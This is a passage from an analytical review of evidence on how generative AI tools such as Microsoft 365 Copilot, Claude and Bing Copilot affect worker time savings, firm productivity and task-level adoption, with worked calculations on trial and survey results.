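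The January figures, from *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, are also smaller than the later ones because they cover only the time a message was open for reading. The later figures count whole Outlook sessions, which continue through gaps of up to 15 minutes between messages. A session therefore includes time spent writing replies, but it may also include ten minutes on a spreadsheet. Workers with Copilot fitted their e-mail into fewer sessions, so some of the 1.4 hours may be time they used to spend on other work between messages. In May, Dillon and colleagues also estimated that regular users gained almost four hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without e-mail, which may be valuable but does not mean that they worked four hours less.

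Results from single firms can look much better than the average. Microsoft has publicised a 31% reduction in reading time at a consumer goods company and a 23% reduction at a telecommunications company. Across the 56 firms in the January report, the reduction was 7%.

### Why meetings did not get shorter

Workers used Copilot more in Teams than in any other program, but they spent as much time in meetings as before. In the May version, average meeting time was 5.2 hours a week, and workers with access to Copilot spent about five minutes more, with a standard error of just under three minutes. The 95% confidence interval rules out an average reduction of more than about a minute a week.

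Earlier versions of the paper explain the contrast by separating behaviour that workers can change on their own from behaviour that needs coordination. An employee can read a summary instead of a long exchange without asking anyone, but shortening a weekly meeting requires the others to agree that half an hour is enough. Agreement among several people is one of the listed requirements for indirect gains. By this explanation, the software and data needed to change meetings were available, but people's habits had not changed.

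Dillon and colleagues considered another explanation. Copilot kept a record of meetings, which might have made them more useful. Teams might then have held more of them, for example to brainstorm, and the extra time could have cancelled out the savings. The mix of meetings should then have changed, but the researchers found little sign of this. Time in recurring meetings did not change, and large meetings increased mainly in the first month, probably because firms were holding training sessions. Workers with Copilot were slightly more likely to join late or leave early, which a person can decide to do alone.

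The pattern of use across firms also fits the coordination explanation. At firms where few people used Copilot, they tended to use it for e-mail, while use in Teams was relatively more common at firms with high overall use. Meeting summaries may be worth more when several participants rely on them.

A simpler possible explanation is that the tool saves people the effort of taking notes but doesn't shorten the discussion, so the gain would not appear in meeting time. The trial cannot rule this out because it did not measure how long people spent writing up meetings afterwards.

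A better test would compare teams where many members have the tool with teams where few do. Dillon and colleagues split the sample this way and found no significant differences. But even in the half with more access, on average only 37% of a worker's close colleagues had Copilot, often just one or two people. A team is unlikely to reorganise its meetings around a tool that most of its members don't have.

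The results for documents fit the explanation less well. In the May version, documents that one person wrote alone took as long to finish as before, while those with several contributors sped up, from an average of 12 days to about nine for regular Copilot users. This is the opposite of what one might expect if coordination were the obstacle. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers may have used Copilot to keep track of colleagues' edits, which each of them could do independently. The measure also runs from the first edit until the document was nearly finished, so it includes long periods when nobody was working on it. Over half the participants did not use Word regularly, and the overall estimate for documents was compatible with anything from finishing 10% sooner to finishing 5% later. The evidence on documents is too weak to support or undermine the distinction.

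### Customer support with suggested replies

People often cite a study of customer support by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond as proof that AI brings immediate gains. According to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, the 2023 version of the study found that chat agents resolved 14% more issues per hour when they had an AI assistant.

The assistant worked inside the support process and suggested what agents might write, rather than running as a plain chatbot in a separate window. The 2023 rubric includes a nearly identical product, real-time suggestions for customer service agents, among its examples of software-dependent exposure. The study is therefore evidence about the combined gains from a model and added software, and a company that only gives its agents ChatGPT subscriptions may not see the same 14% gain.

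The trials report results in different units, but one can convert most of them into time per piece of work. If agents resolve 14% more issues in an hour, each issue takes 1/1.14 of the previous time, or about 12% less.

| Tool and work | Reported result | Reduction in time per piece of work |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, set writing tasks | 40% less time | 40% |
| GitHub Copilot, software tasks | 26% more tasks | 21%, if hours stayed the same |
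| AI assistant, customer support | 14% more issues per hour | 12% |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, a week's e-mail | 12% less time | 12%, since the number of replies hardly changed |

None of these reductions reaches 50%, but this does not refute the exposure scores. The rubric concerns single tasks that a worker actually does with AI, whereas each of the three workplace figures averages over many pieces of work, including some that AI did not help with. The e-mail figure also includes people who ignored the tool. Still, multiplying an exposure score by one half to forecast time savings will probably give far too high a number, at least for tools of that generation.

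The table also does not show that plain chatbots save more time than built-in software. The 40% comes from an experiment on tasks that suited the chatbot, while the smaller figures come from ordinary working weeks. Researchers would have to test both kinds of tool on the same work to compare them.

### From selected jobs to a whole workforce

Humlum and Vestergaard studied Danish workers in occupations highly exposed to AI. According to Dillon and colleagues, the study found that 41% of these workers had used ChatGPT at work by the end of 2023, but that the spread of chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours. The study was not a randomised experiment, and employers were actively involved. Humlum and Vestergaard, quoted in Fortune (2025), describe firms as "heavily invested in unlocking the technological potential" while the economic effects remained small.

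Humlum told Fortune that the earlier experiments were incomplete rather than wrong, because most of them had looked at the occupations with the largest time savings. The tasks AI speeds up most include writing marketing copy, job advertisements and software. A survey of many occupations also includes people who do less of this kind of work and save less time.

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) observe that employers have already selected workers with similar levels of education, so experiments inside firms reveal little about how AI affects people with very different schooling.

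A real time saving can disappear in data on a whole workforce. As a rough example, suppose 41% of workers use a tool and each saves two hours in a 40-hour week, as Copilot users did. The average saving across all workers is 0.82 hours, or about 2% of working time. If employers passed on a quarter of that in pay, earnings would rise by about half a percent, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Workers may also keep the saved time for themselves or use it to do the rest of their work more carefully. Earnings and recorded hours are therefore poor evidence of whether individual tasks got faster.

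Time saved on one task can also be lost on another. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* describes a government evaluation in which staff saved time on writing but took about 35 minutes longer on scheduling tasks with Copilot. Nearly a third said that presentations and code reviews needed more checking. Colleagues outside the pilot noticed no change in output. Much of this evidence is self-reported, so it is weaker than the activity logs in the trial by Dillon and colleagues. It is still useful because those logs cannot show whether workers who saved time on e-mail spent it correcting Copilot's mistakes in other tasks.

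### Software that works as soon as it is bought

Under the 2023 rubric, Copilot is partly a software-dependent tool because it reads exchanges that may be longer than 2,000 words and searches an organisation's own messages. Yet workers spent less time on e-mail in the first month, with no redesign of their work. Microsoft began supplying Copilot to the firms in the trial within months of the rubric's publication. It could do so quickly because it already made the e-mail program and stored the data, so one licence supplied both the interface and access to the data. An insurance company whose claims files are in its own old system would have no such product to buy.

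Once the software is on sale, a task that depends on it can speed up as quickly as one that needs only a chatbot. In the Copilot trial, the change that did not occur may have needed colleagues to agree. The results therefore suggest that whether a worker can act alone or needs others to change matters more than whether the tool is a chatbot or added software.

The added software may still matter despite these results. Workers in the Copilot trial's comparison group could often use ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. To the extent that they did, the 1.4 hours saved reflect what Copilot's connection to workers' e-mail added to a plain chatbot, which is close to the difference between direct and software-dependent exposure. Dillon and colleagues did not record how many people in either group used other AI tools, so the share of the saving due to the connection is unknown.

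The trials also leave out the most informative combination of tool and task:

| | Plain chatbot | AI built into the worker's software |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the rubric calls direct | Set writing tasks | Programming with GitHub Copilot |
| Tasks the rubric calls software-dependent | None of these trials | Customer support with suggested replies |

An insurance company could fill the empty cell by randomly assigning its clerks to work with no AI, a chatbot, or a chatbot connected to the claims files, and timing them on letters and claims enquiries. If the rubric is right, only the clerks with the connected chatbot will answer enquiries much faster. The company would have to specify which chatbot it used, because one that can log in to the claims system through a browser might work as well as the connected one.

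## Studies in which firms reorganised work or built AI into their processes

Only studies in which firms changed something besides the tool can test whether firms gain more from AI once they have added the missing software, data or way of working.

Such a test has to separate the benefit of the change from the benefit of AI. An insurance company that tidies its claims files may answer customers faster even if it never buys a chatbot. Let Y(a, c) be a firm's output, where a is 1 if the firm has AI and 0 if not, and c is 1 if it has made the change and 0 if not. The change is a complement to AI if

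Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) > Y(1,0) − Y(0,0).

AI must add more to output in firms that have made the change than in firms that have not. Testing this requires data on firms with both AI and the change, firms with only one of them, and firms with neither. Most studies cover only two of these four groups.

### Startups that learned how others had reorganised

Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, studied 515 high-growth startups in a three-month online accelerator, a programme that trains and advises young companies. The median startup had a team of four, according to Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI*. The researchers gave every startup AI and varied only what the startups learned about reorganising. Each received about $25,000 in credits and partner tools, and three hours of technical training a week.

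Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* compares two groups of firms that attended different weekly one-hour workshops. The 260 control firms followed a standard course on defining their customers and testing their ideas, while the other 255 studied how companies had reorganised production around AI. One example was FazeShift, which handles unpaid invoices. That work usually takes eight steps, with a clerk copying data between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. FazeShift automated the whole sequence and left people to deal with the exceptions. Another example was Gamma, where a single product manager can now release features that used to pass through a designer, an engineer and a tester. Gamma's staff also began writing tests to check whether the AI's changes improve the product.

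| Outcome | Treated firms compared with control firms |
|---|---|
| AI uses found | 8.8 against 6.1 (44% more) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of having paying customers | 18% higher (11 percentage points) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less (about $220,000) |
| Demand for labour | No change |

The revenue figure is an average, and the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so a typical startup probably gained much less. The sums were also small. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a startup that went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue during the ten-week programme. The capital figure is the amount founders wanted to raise, which may differ from what they later needed.

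Firms were assigned to workshops at random, so the results are good evidence that the workshops caused the gains. Lack of access or technical skill cannot explain the gap, since both groups had the same tools and training. *The Mapping Problem*, on the blog thinkingaides, reports that founders with a technical background gained no more than the others. Kim and colleagues conclude that firms struggle to discover where in their production AI is worth using, which they call the mapping problem. Bresnahan and Greenstein would have called such discoveries co-invention. The case studies let the treated founders use inventions that other companies had already developed.

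The experiment does not prove that redesign itself raised revenue. Kim and colleagues randomised information about redesign, and a treated founder could respond by adding more AI uses without changing any sequence of steps. They estimate that each additional use raised revenue by 26%. The treated firms found 2.7 more uses on average, and

1.26^2.7 ≈ 1.87,

which is almost exactly the overall revenue effect. The estimate therefore credits the whole gain to the number of uses, and it holds only if the workshops had no other way of raising revenue.

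Some of the 39.5% fall in capital demand may come from the business advice in the case studies rather than from greater use of AI. One case study describes Ranger, a software-testing company that first sold its service as manual work, then automated the routine steps and put off raising money. A founder could copy that plan, and ask investors for less, without using more AI. The control firms took a different course rather than none, so part of the gap may also reflect what that course encouraged them to do.

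Much of the data came from the founders' own weekly reports. Two people independently checked every reported use, but thinkingaides notes that one of the uses counted was drafting applications to accelerators, which has little to do with production. Kim and colleagues also counted tasks without measuring quality or errors, according to the same post. Until a customer complained, a startup that replaced its part-time designer with AI and didn't check the designs would look more productive even if they were flawed.

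A four-person startup can reorganise faster than an insurer, which would have to persuade its claims, legal and computing departments. The experiment is therefore better evidence that firms miss valuable uses of AI than that large firms could adopt those uses within ten weeks. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* found no clear average gain among Kenyan entrepreneurs who had an AI adviser but no such course, although small Kenyan businesses and accelerator startups differ in many other ways.

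### A new procedure that made the work worse

Reorganising around AI can also backfire. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, ran an experiment with 388 employees of a large American retailer, all of whom had the same AI tool. Those who worked in pairs and had to follow a set procedure for using it together produced far fewer documents than employees who used it as they liked, and the documents were worse. Other employees received training that presented AI as a partner to think with, and the best documents from this group were better than the best from employees without the training.

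Farach and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, but their finding that a recommended way of working did harm is unlikely to help sell them. The experiment covered only one session, and the employees might have got better at the procedure with practice. Even so, a manager cannot assume that a firm will get more from a tool just by drawing up a new process for it.

### One person or two at Procter & Gamble

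The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble usually develops new product ideas in small teams from its commercial and research departments. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, tested whether one person with AI could do as well as a team. In 2024 they had 791 of the company's professionals spend a day on real problems from their own business units. Some worked alone and others in pairs with one member from each department, and some in each group had a chatbot based on GPT-4. Comparing the four combinations can test whether AI and teamwork are complements.

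Experts rated the quality of each proposal without knowing how it was produced. The table shows average quality in standard deviations above that of proposals by people working alone without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 |
| Pair | 0.24 | 0.39 |

AI added 0.37 to the work of one person but only 0.15 to the work of a pair, and the gain for pairs could be due to chance. On average, AI partly substituted for a colleague. One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, in half the working hours.

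The result is different for the best proposals. Among people working alone without AI, 5.8% produced a proposal that ranked in the top tenth. AI raised that share by 1.9 percentage points for individuals and by 5.5 points for pairs. This pattern would fit AI and teamwork being complements, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm this. A company that needs many decent proposals might let people work alone with AI, while one that depends on a few outstanding products has more reason to keep its pairs.

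The experiment also bears on indirect gains that depend on agreement among several people. Procter & Gamble's executives had complained that it was hard to find a time when the research and commercial departments could meet. When employees worked alone without AI, researchers tended to suggest technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI both groups suggested a similar mix. AI can therefore make some of the meeting unnecessary for an early proposal, but both departments must still agree to manufacture the product.

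People may also remain useful for choosing between ideas. Each participant or pair wrote down five ideas and developed one. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37% in the groups with AI. The groups with AI still produced better final proposals, because they started with better ideas.

Most of the pairs were strangers who worked together online for one day, so a team with years of shared experience might lose more if the company split it up. The people with AI had an hour of training and a list of suggested prompts. 38% of them used the prompts, and the others did equally well. Procter & Gamble gave money to the Harvard institute involved, and one of the researchers had previously been a paid consultant to the company.

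### Seven workflows at an online retailer

Between September 2023 and June 2024, a large international shopping platform built generative AI into seven of its workflows. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared customers who got the new version with customers who got the old one, except in the advertising experiment, where they compared products. Assignment was random, and prices and the rest of the workflow stayed the same.

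| Workflow | What the comparison group got | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A notice that no customer service was available | Sales up 16.3% |
| Interpreting search queries in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation | Sales up 2.9% |
| Product descriptions | Text by people, or none | Sales up 2.1% |
| Marketing messages to phones | About 2,000 standard messages by staff | No clear effect on sales (up 1.6%) |
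| Titles for Google advertisements | The sellers' own titles | No clear effect on sales (down 4.5%) |
| Contesting customers' payment disputes | Sellers and outsourced staff | Success rate up 15% |
| Translating live chat | Agents in the Philippines writing in English | Customer satisfaction up 5.2% |

The platform's analysts supplied the last two results without saying how likely those results were to be due to chance. One of the researchers worked for the platform, and two others had consulted for it.

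Nearly all of this work is software-dependent as the 2023 rubric defines it. A customer could not have got the same help by opening ChatGPT, because the platform first had to connect the model to its shop. The company began connecting it in early 2023, months before the first experiment. Once the software was running, sales rose within weeks or even days.

The same technical team built all seven applications, so differences in skill or management are unlikely to explain why some worked better. Fang and colleagues attribute the differences to what each customer would have had otherwise. The chatbot did best because the alternative was no service. Better product descriptions raised sales by 6.5% where the original text had fewer than 50 words, and made no clear difference where it was longer. An exposure score cannot capture this because it does not account for how well the firm already does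 the task.

The model in the advertising experiment had no special training in writing advertisements. Its titles seem to have left out words that shoppers search for, and they got fewer views and clicks than the sellers' titles. A model trained for the job might have done better, but Fang and colleagues did not test one. The results may understate the effect of the AI-written phone messages, because only about 40% of the customers in the AI group received one. The share of customers who bought something still rose by 3%.

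Further tests of the chatbot come closer to a redesign, because the platform divided the work between AI and people. In one version, the chatbot answered first and passed difficult cases to a human agent. Sales were 25% higher than with no service and 11.5% higher than with human agents alone, although the second estimate is less certain. Fang and colleagues see strong complementarities between AI and human labour. The combination does seem to raise sales more than either one alone, but the figures do not meet the stricter definition of a complement. Human agents alone raised sales by an implied 12% or so (1.25/1.115 ≈ 1.12), so the chatbot added about 13 points where agents were already available and 16 where they were not. Given the margins of error, the two gains could easily be equal.

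Fang and colleagues put the combined value of the four applications with higher sales, including the phone messages, at about $5 per customer per year in revenue, not profit. They assumed that the separate gains add up. Managers had picked the workflows they found most promising, so the next seven might bring less. The platform evidently expected more gains, because it had over 60 applications by 2025.

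### Do well-run firms explain the results?

Many accounts of successful AI projects credit the organisation. Pereira and colleagues, whose cases were all successes, write that the difference between them "was never the AI model". But well-run firms are more likely to reorganise, and they would have grown faster even without reorganising.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose productivity grows by 5% a year in well-run firms and 1% in badly run ones, whatever they do with AI. If 80% of the firms that reorganise are well run, their average growth is

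0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2%.

If only 20% of the other firms are well run, theirs is

0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8%.

The firms that reorganised appear to gain 2.4 percentage points a year from a change that did nothing.

The startup experiment avoids this problem because random assignment spread good and bad managers across both groups. So do the experiments at Procter & Gamble and the two retailers, where each comparison was between people or customers at the same company. But none of these experiments randomised a long reorganisation of an established firm, the subject of much of the debate about indirect exposure. Evidence on such reorganisations has to come from surveys and company records.

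*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses a Gallup survey that followed more than 30,000 US employees from 2023 to early 2026. Gallup is one of Makridis's employers. Employees who thought their organisation had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week. A strategy may encourage people to use AI, but frequent users may also be more likely to notice that one exists. Employees who saw a clear strategy also tended to get helpful feedback from their managers, so the strategy measure may partly reflect good management.

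In the survey, frequent AI users were more engaged in their work than other employees only where there was a clear strategy, and the difference between the two situations was 0.213 standard deviations. When Makridis compared the same people at different times, that difference fell to 0.064. This comparison removes the effect of anything about a person that stays constant, so much of the original association may have come from the kind of people who work in well-led organisations. However, errors in survey answers tend to shrink estimates of this sort, so the true figure could be somewhat higher.

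Among people who changed employers, Makridis also found that frequent AI use without a clear strategy was associated with 0.272 standard deviations more burnout. A clear strategy offset 0.234 of that, leaving a difference close to zero, so it seems to come with less strain from using AI but not with a benefit. Someone who moves to a better-run company may also get a kinder manager and a lighter workload, and the survey cannot fully separate these from the AI strategy. Engagement and burnout do not measure output, and the survey's evidence on productivity is employees' own view of their gains. Frequent users who trusted their leaders reported considerably larger gains.

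### Managers who may withhold permission

Some changes need a manager's support, and information about AI can weaken that support. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain one of three two-minute videos. One summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, another evidence that it may displace workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

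Managers who saw the video about displacement were 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations less willing to adopt AI or argue for it. About two in three of them were less willing than the average manager in the neutral group. They also planned to employ fewer people, so they were not simply choosing workers over AI. The video about productivity had no effect on average, probably because most managers already thought well of AI. It did make managers with little experience of AI more willing to promote it.

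The video on displacement drew partly on the exposure research by Eloundou and colleagues. If managers respond the same way outside a survey, publishing high exposure scores could slow adoption, even though readers often take those scores to predict it. But Merritt and colleagues measured intentions minutes after a video, and a manager with a target to meet next quarter may act differently.

### Spending on software, data and training

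Indirect exposure implies that firms that also pay for complements should gain more from AI, and company data allow a broader test of this. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, found that adopting AI raised labour productivity in European firms by 4% without reducing employment. The gains were mainly in medium-sized and large firms, and investment in software and data or in staff training played a critical part. This agrees with the prediction, but firms also choose how much to train their staff, and a method that accounts for the choice to adopt AI does not automatically account for that one.

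Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that AI adoption was widespread but mostly limited to subscriptions. The typical firm showed little "capital deepening" (an increase in capital per worker), whereas Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the European productivity gains to capital deepening. Both findings can be true if a minority of firms that invested heavily raised the European average. They could also differ because the studies cover different firms, years and kinds of AI.

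Surveys often cannot distinguish firms that only adopt an AI tool from firms that reorganise work around it. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) points out that official statistics count a company as an AI user whether it has bought an assistant for drafting e-mails or rebuilt its main production process. Suppose nine firms in ten gain 1% from a subscription and the tenth gains 20% from a redesign. The average gain is 2.9%, which is far from what the redesigned firm gained. A small average effect is therefore weak evidence either for or against large gains from reorganising.

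The clearest evidence that such gains can be slow comes from American factories. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues used data for 2017 and 2021 that they collected with the US Census Bureau. Manufacturers that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable at first, but did better later. In the meantime they bought more robots, employed fewer people and held more half-finished goods, as one would expect when factories change how they work. The data predate ChatGPT and concern industrial AI, so they do not show how long an office would need to adapt to a language model. The startups and the shopping platform saw gains within weeks, but the startups had little existing production to disrupt and the platform changed little of its own.

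## Which exposed tasks people actually do with AI

If a chatbot alone can speed up directly exposed tasks, workers should have started using AI for those tasks first, and for tasks that need added software only after somebody built it. Chat logs, a large survey and job adverts can help to check this. They show where people have turned to AI, but not how much time it saved them.

### Claude use by exposure label

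In their March 2026 study for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory matched Claude usage from four of the company's earlier reports to O\*NET tasks and grouped it by the tasks' 2023 exposure labels. Tasks rated E1 accounted for 68% of usage and tasks rated E0 for 3%, which leaves 29% for software-dependent tasks.

The classes differ greatly in size, so their shares of usage need adjusting. According to *Who Counts as Exposed?*, GPT-4 put 13.5% of tasks in E1 and 41.4% in E2 or E3. Dividing each class's share of usage by its share of tasks gives its average usage per task, on a scale where the average for all tasks is 1.

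| 2023 label | Share of Claude usage | Share of all tasks | Usage per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 68% | 13.5% | 5.0 |
| E2 or E3 | 29% | 41.4% | 0.70 |
| E0 | 3% | 45.1% | 0.07 |

A directly exposed task received about seven times as much AI use as a software-dependent one, which is what the split predicts. But a software-dependent task received about ten times as much use as an unexposed one, so many people evidently did not wait for special software.

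The sevenfold gap does not mean that workers are seven times as likely to use AI for a direct task. Bick and colleagues break down the number of chats about a task into three factors:

chats = amount of the task in the economy × share of workers who use AI for it × chats each time.

If direct tasks were twice as common as software-dependent ones and each needed twice as many chats, an adoption rate only 1.75 times as high would produce the same sevenfold gap (2 × 2 × 1.75 = 7). The Claude data count a whole conversation as one chat, so extra messages within a conversation don't inflate the count, but a programmer may still start a dozen conversations about one program.

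Programming affects the ratio because Claude's users do a lot of it and the rubric lists writing code as direct exposure. In an early release of the Claude data, designing computer systems and applications made up 16.7% of use. If all of that was in E1, removing it would lower the ratio from about seven to a little over five. Programming includes other activities too, so removing all of it would lower the ratio further. But the gap would disappear only if programming made up about 59 of the 68 percentage points.

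Chats can also be matched to the wrong tasks, because the model that sorts them usually has no information about the user's occupation. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks for help with data for a research project. O\*NET includes this work under researching topics in the professor's field, but the classifier may record it as analysing data, a task that O\*NET assigns to other occupations. In OpenAI's logs, more than 15% of chats are classified as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose O\*NET lists include that task. Lawyers and managers edit too, but O\*NET includes their editing in larger tasks.

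This probably exaggerates the sevenfold gap. Editing and coding are typical E1 work, so a chat about one step of a software-dependent task can be classified as direct. Nobody has estimated the size of this effect. Records from other companies might also give a different ratio, because users and methods differ a lot between platforms. Across 332 work activities, the correlation between Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage shares is 0.38, and the correlation between Anthropic's and Microsoft's is only 0.08.

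### A free chatbot without access to company files

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 200,000 conversations that Americans had with Bing Copilot between January and September 2024. Copilot was Microsoft's free public chatbot, a tool much like the one in the 2023 rubric. Half of the conversations were a representative sample, and the other half were ones that users had rated with a thumbs up or down.

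For each conversation, a language model listed the activities the user was trying to do and, separately, those the chatbot performed. Someone who asks how to fix a printer, for example, is doing repair work, while the chatbot is explaining technical details. In 40% of conversations, the two lists had nothing in common. A chatbot can therefore help with a manual job without doing any of the manual work.

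The study also measured success, which the Claude usage shares do not. A language model judged whether Copilot had completed each task, but its judgements correlated strongly with users' own ratings. Copilot did best at writing, explaining and communicating, and worse at analysing data and creating images. These results fit the split between direct and indirect exposure fairly well, since text work is directly exposed under the rubric and raters expected many mathematical jobs to need added software.

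Data analysis seems to have become much easier to do with AI since then. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, which ran from August 2025 to May 2026, 57.5% of workers who analyse data for trends used generative AI to do it, one of the highest rates for any task. The two studies measure different things, but the change is what one would expect if ordinary chatbots had gained abilities that used to require additional software.

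Tomlinson and colleagues also combined use, success and the importance of each activity into a score for every occupation. This score correlates at 0.73 with the 2023 exposure scores. The correlation supports the general ranking of occupations but does not test the distinction between E1 and E2. All the researchers worked for Microsoft at the time of the study.

### From chat logs to "observed exposure"

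Massenkoff and McCrory designed a measure to combine what AI can do with what people use it for. They call it "observed exposure", although it mainly measures use.

A task scores 0 if its 2023 label was E0 or if it appears fewer than 100 times in Claude's work-related traffic. Otherwise its score ranges from 0.5, if people only use Claude to help with the task, to 1, if they hand it over completely. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by the time workers spend on each task.

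Suppose the insurance clerk spends 40% of the week on letters, 40% on claims enquiries and 20% on data entry. Claude's records contain many letters that people wrote with its help, too few claims enquiries to count, and plenty of fully automated data entry. The clerk's occupation scores

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.40.

By the 2023 labels, AI could speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered only 33%. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which gives only half credit to a task done with Claude's help, even if everyone does it that way. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75%, and data entry keyers had 67%. About 30% of US workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, were in occupations with no coverage.

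The measure cannot show whether E0 labels are right, because it sets every E0 task to zero even if people use AI for it. It is also somewhat dated, because the published task data come from traffic in August and November 2025, according to *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*.

Drug refills, which GPT-4 labelled as directly exposed, may be missing from the Claude data because clinics use another company's model. The survey by Bick and colleagues makes that explanation less likely, because it covers every product and still finds little use for similar work. Only 4.9% of workers who prescribe treatments or devices used generative AI for that task, and 14.3% of those who order medical tests or procedures did. The survey has no figure for refills. Slow adoption may explain the missing use, but the label may also be doubtful, since someone still has to approve each refill.

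People also use AI for tasks where it cannot halve the time needed. When Mouchel and colleagues checked their own index, which was fitted to Claude use, they found that 304 of the 1,288 tasks with recorded use were rated unexposed. Most of these 304 tasks involved some drafting or documentation, but that was not the main work. For example, a site inspector who writes the report with Claude may save 20 minutes on a job that takes all day.

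### Why the label predicts volume better than presence

Another result in *Who Counts as Exposed?* seems to conflict with the sevenfold gap. Of the 1,863 tasks that GPT-4 had rated as exposed in some way, 257 had enough Claude traffic to pass the 100-observation threshold. The paper tested whether the 2023 label distinguished these 257 from the rest.

They measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen task with recorded use has a higher score than a randomly chosen task without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The 2023 label had an AUC of 0.543.

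Because these tasks have only two possible labels, direct and software-dependent, the formula is simple. If *p* is the share of used tasks labelled direct and *q* is the same share among unused tasks, then

AUC = 1/2 + (p − q)/2.

An AUC of 0.543 means *p* is only 8.6 percentage points higher than *q*. For example, if 24% of the unused tasks were direct, about 33% of the used ones were.

The two results are compatible because the usage shares measure how much traffic a class receives, whereas the AUC depends on how many of its tasks pass a threshold. With the shares in this example, about 18% of direct tasks and 12% of software-dependent tasks pass, so a direct task is only about 1.4 times as likely to pass. But the average direct task receives about seven times as much use, so the direct tasks that pass must average about five times as much traffic as the software-dependent tasks that pass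 (7.2/1.44 = 5). This estimate is approximate because the figures cover different periods and some use falls below the threshold, but it suggests that a fairly small number of direct tasks, probably including much of the coding and writing, account for most of the gap.

The threshold is also harder to reach for tasks that few people do. A few hundred people in a small occupation could all use Claude for a task and still produce too little traffic, while a task that a million clerks share can reach the threshold even if only a small fraction of them use Claude for it.

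This does not fully explain the 2023 label's poor performance, because newer ratings did better on the same tasks. The combined ratings of seven newer models had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.67. Some of the improvement came from their finer scale, but their AUCs were still about 0.60 or more when Mouchel and colleagues rounded the ratings to the three levels of the old score. The label is therefore a poor guide to whether people use AI for a particular exposed task, even though the tasks they use AI for most are mostly directly exposed.

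### What workers say they use AI for

Surveys avoid some of the problems with chat logs. Bick and colleagues used four rounds of the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of about 5,000 American adults per round. Respondents gave their occupation and saw the ten most important work activities that O\*NET lists for it. They marked the activities they did, and those who used generative AI at work then marked the ones it regularly helped with.

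The researchers used the answers to calculate the share of people doing each task who use AI for it. The calculation counts each person once, however many chats they start, and includes people who never use AI. The survey's main weaknesses are that it relies on people's own reports, omits tasks outside the top ten, and may miss AI built into other software if people don't notice it.

By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. If workers used it much more for direct tasks than for software-dependent ones, alpha, which counts only direct tasks, should predict adoption well. The table shows how strongly GPT-4's 2023 scores correlate with the survey results and with Claude use.

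| 2023 score | AI use by occupation, survey | AI use by task, survey | Claude use by occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Beta | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Zeta | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

In the survey, alpha explains only 4.5% of the variation in adoption between occupations, while beta explains 40% and zeta 50%. For variation between tasks, the figures are 6.5%, 34% and 44%. (Each figure is the square of an unrounded correlation.) An index from 2021 that does not distinguish direct from software-dependent tasks explains 53% of the variation between occupations, slightly more than zeta.

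Bick and colleagues do not report a separate result for software-dependent tasks, and alpha's poor performance alone does not show that people use AI as much for these tasks as for directly exposed ones. Alpha scores software-dependent tasks at zero, the same as bricklaying, so it would perform poorly even if people used AI for these tasks only moderately.

The rise from beta to zeta is more informative, because beta should fit best if software-dependent tasks contributed half as much to adoption as direct tasks. Zeta fits better in the survey, so the best weight for software-dependent tasks must be above one half. In the Claude chat logs, beta fits better than either alpha or zeta. The survey therefore gives much less support than the chat logs to the split between direct and software-dependent tasks.

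Several things could explain this. GPT-4 may have mislabelled many direct tasks in 2023, and people and GPT-4 agreed little on that label. Products may have improved enough by 2025 that workers could do many software-dependent tasks with an ordinary subscription. Some employers had built or bought the missing software. Workers may also use AI for the easy parts of a task without halving its total time. The published survey analysis cannot separate these explanations because it does not compare plain chatbots with tools that employers had connected to their own systems.

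### Which jobs use AI less than predicted

Insurance claims and policy processing clerks are among the occupations where adoption of generative AI is furthest below what the exposure scores suggest. Bick and colleagues used zeta to predict that 61% of these clerks would use it, but only 34% did.

| Occupation | Predicted use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
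| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 61% | 34% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
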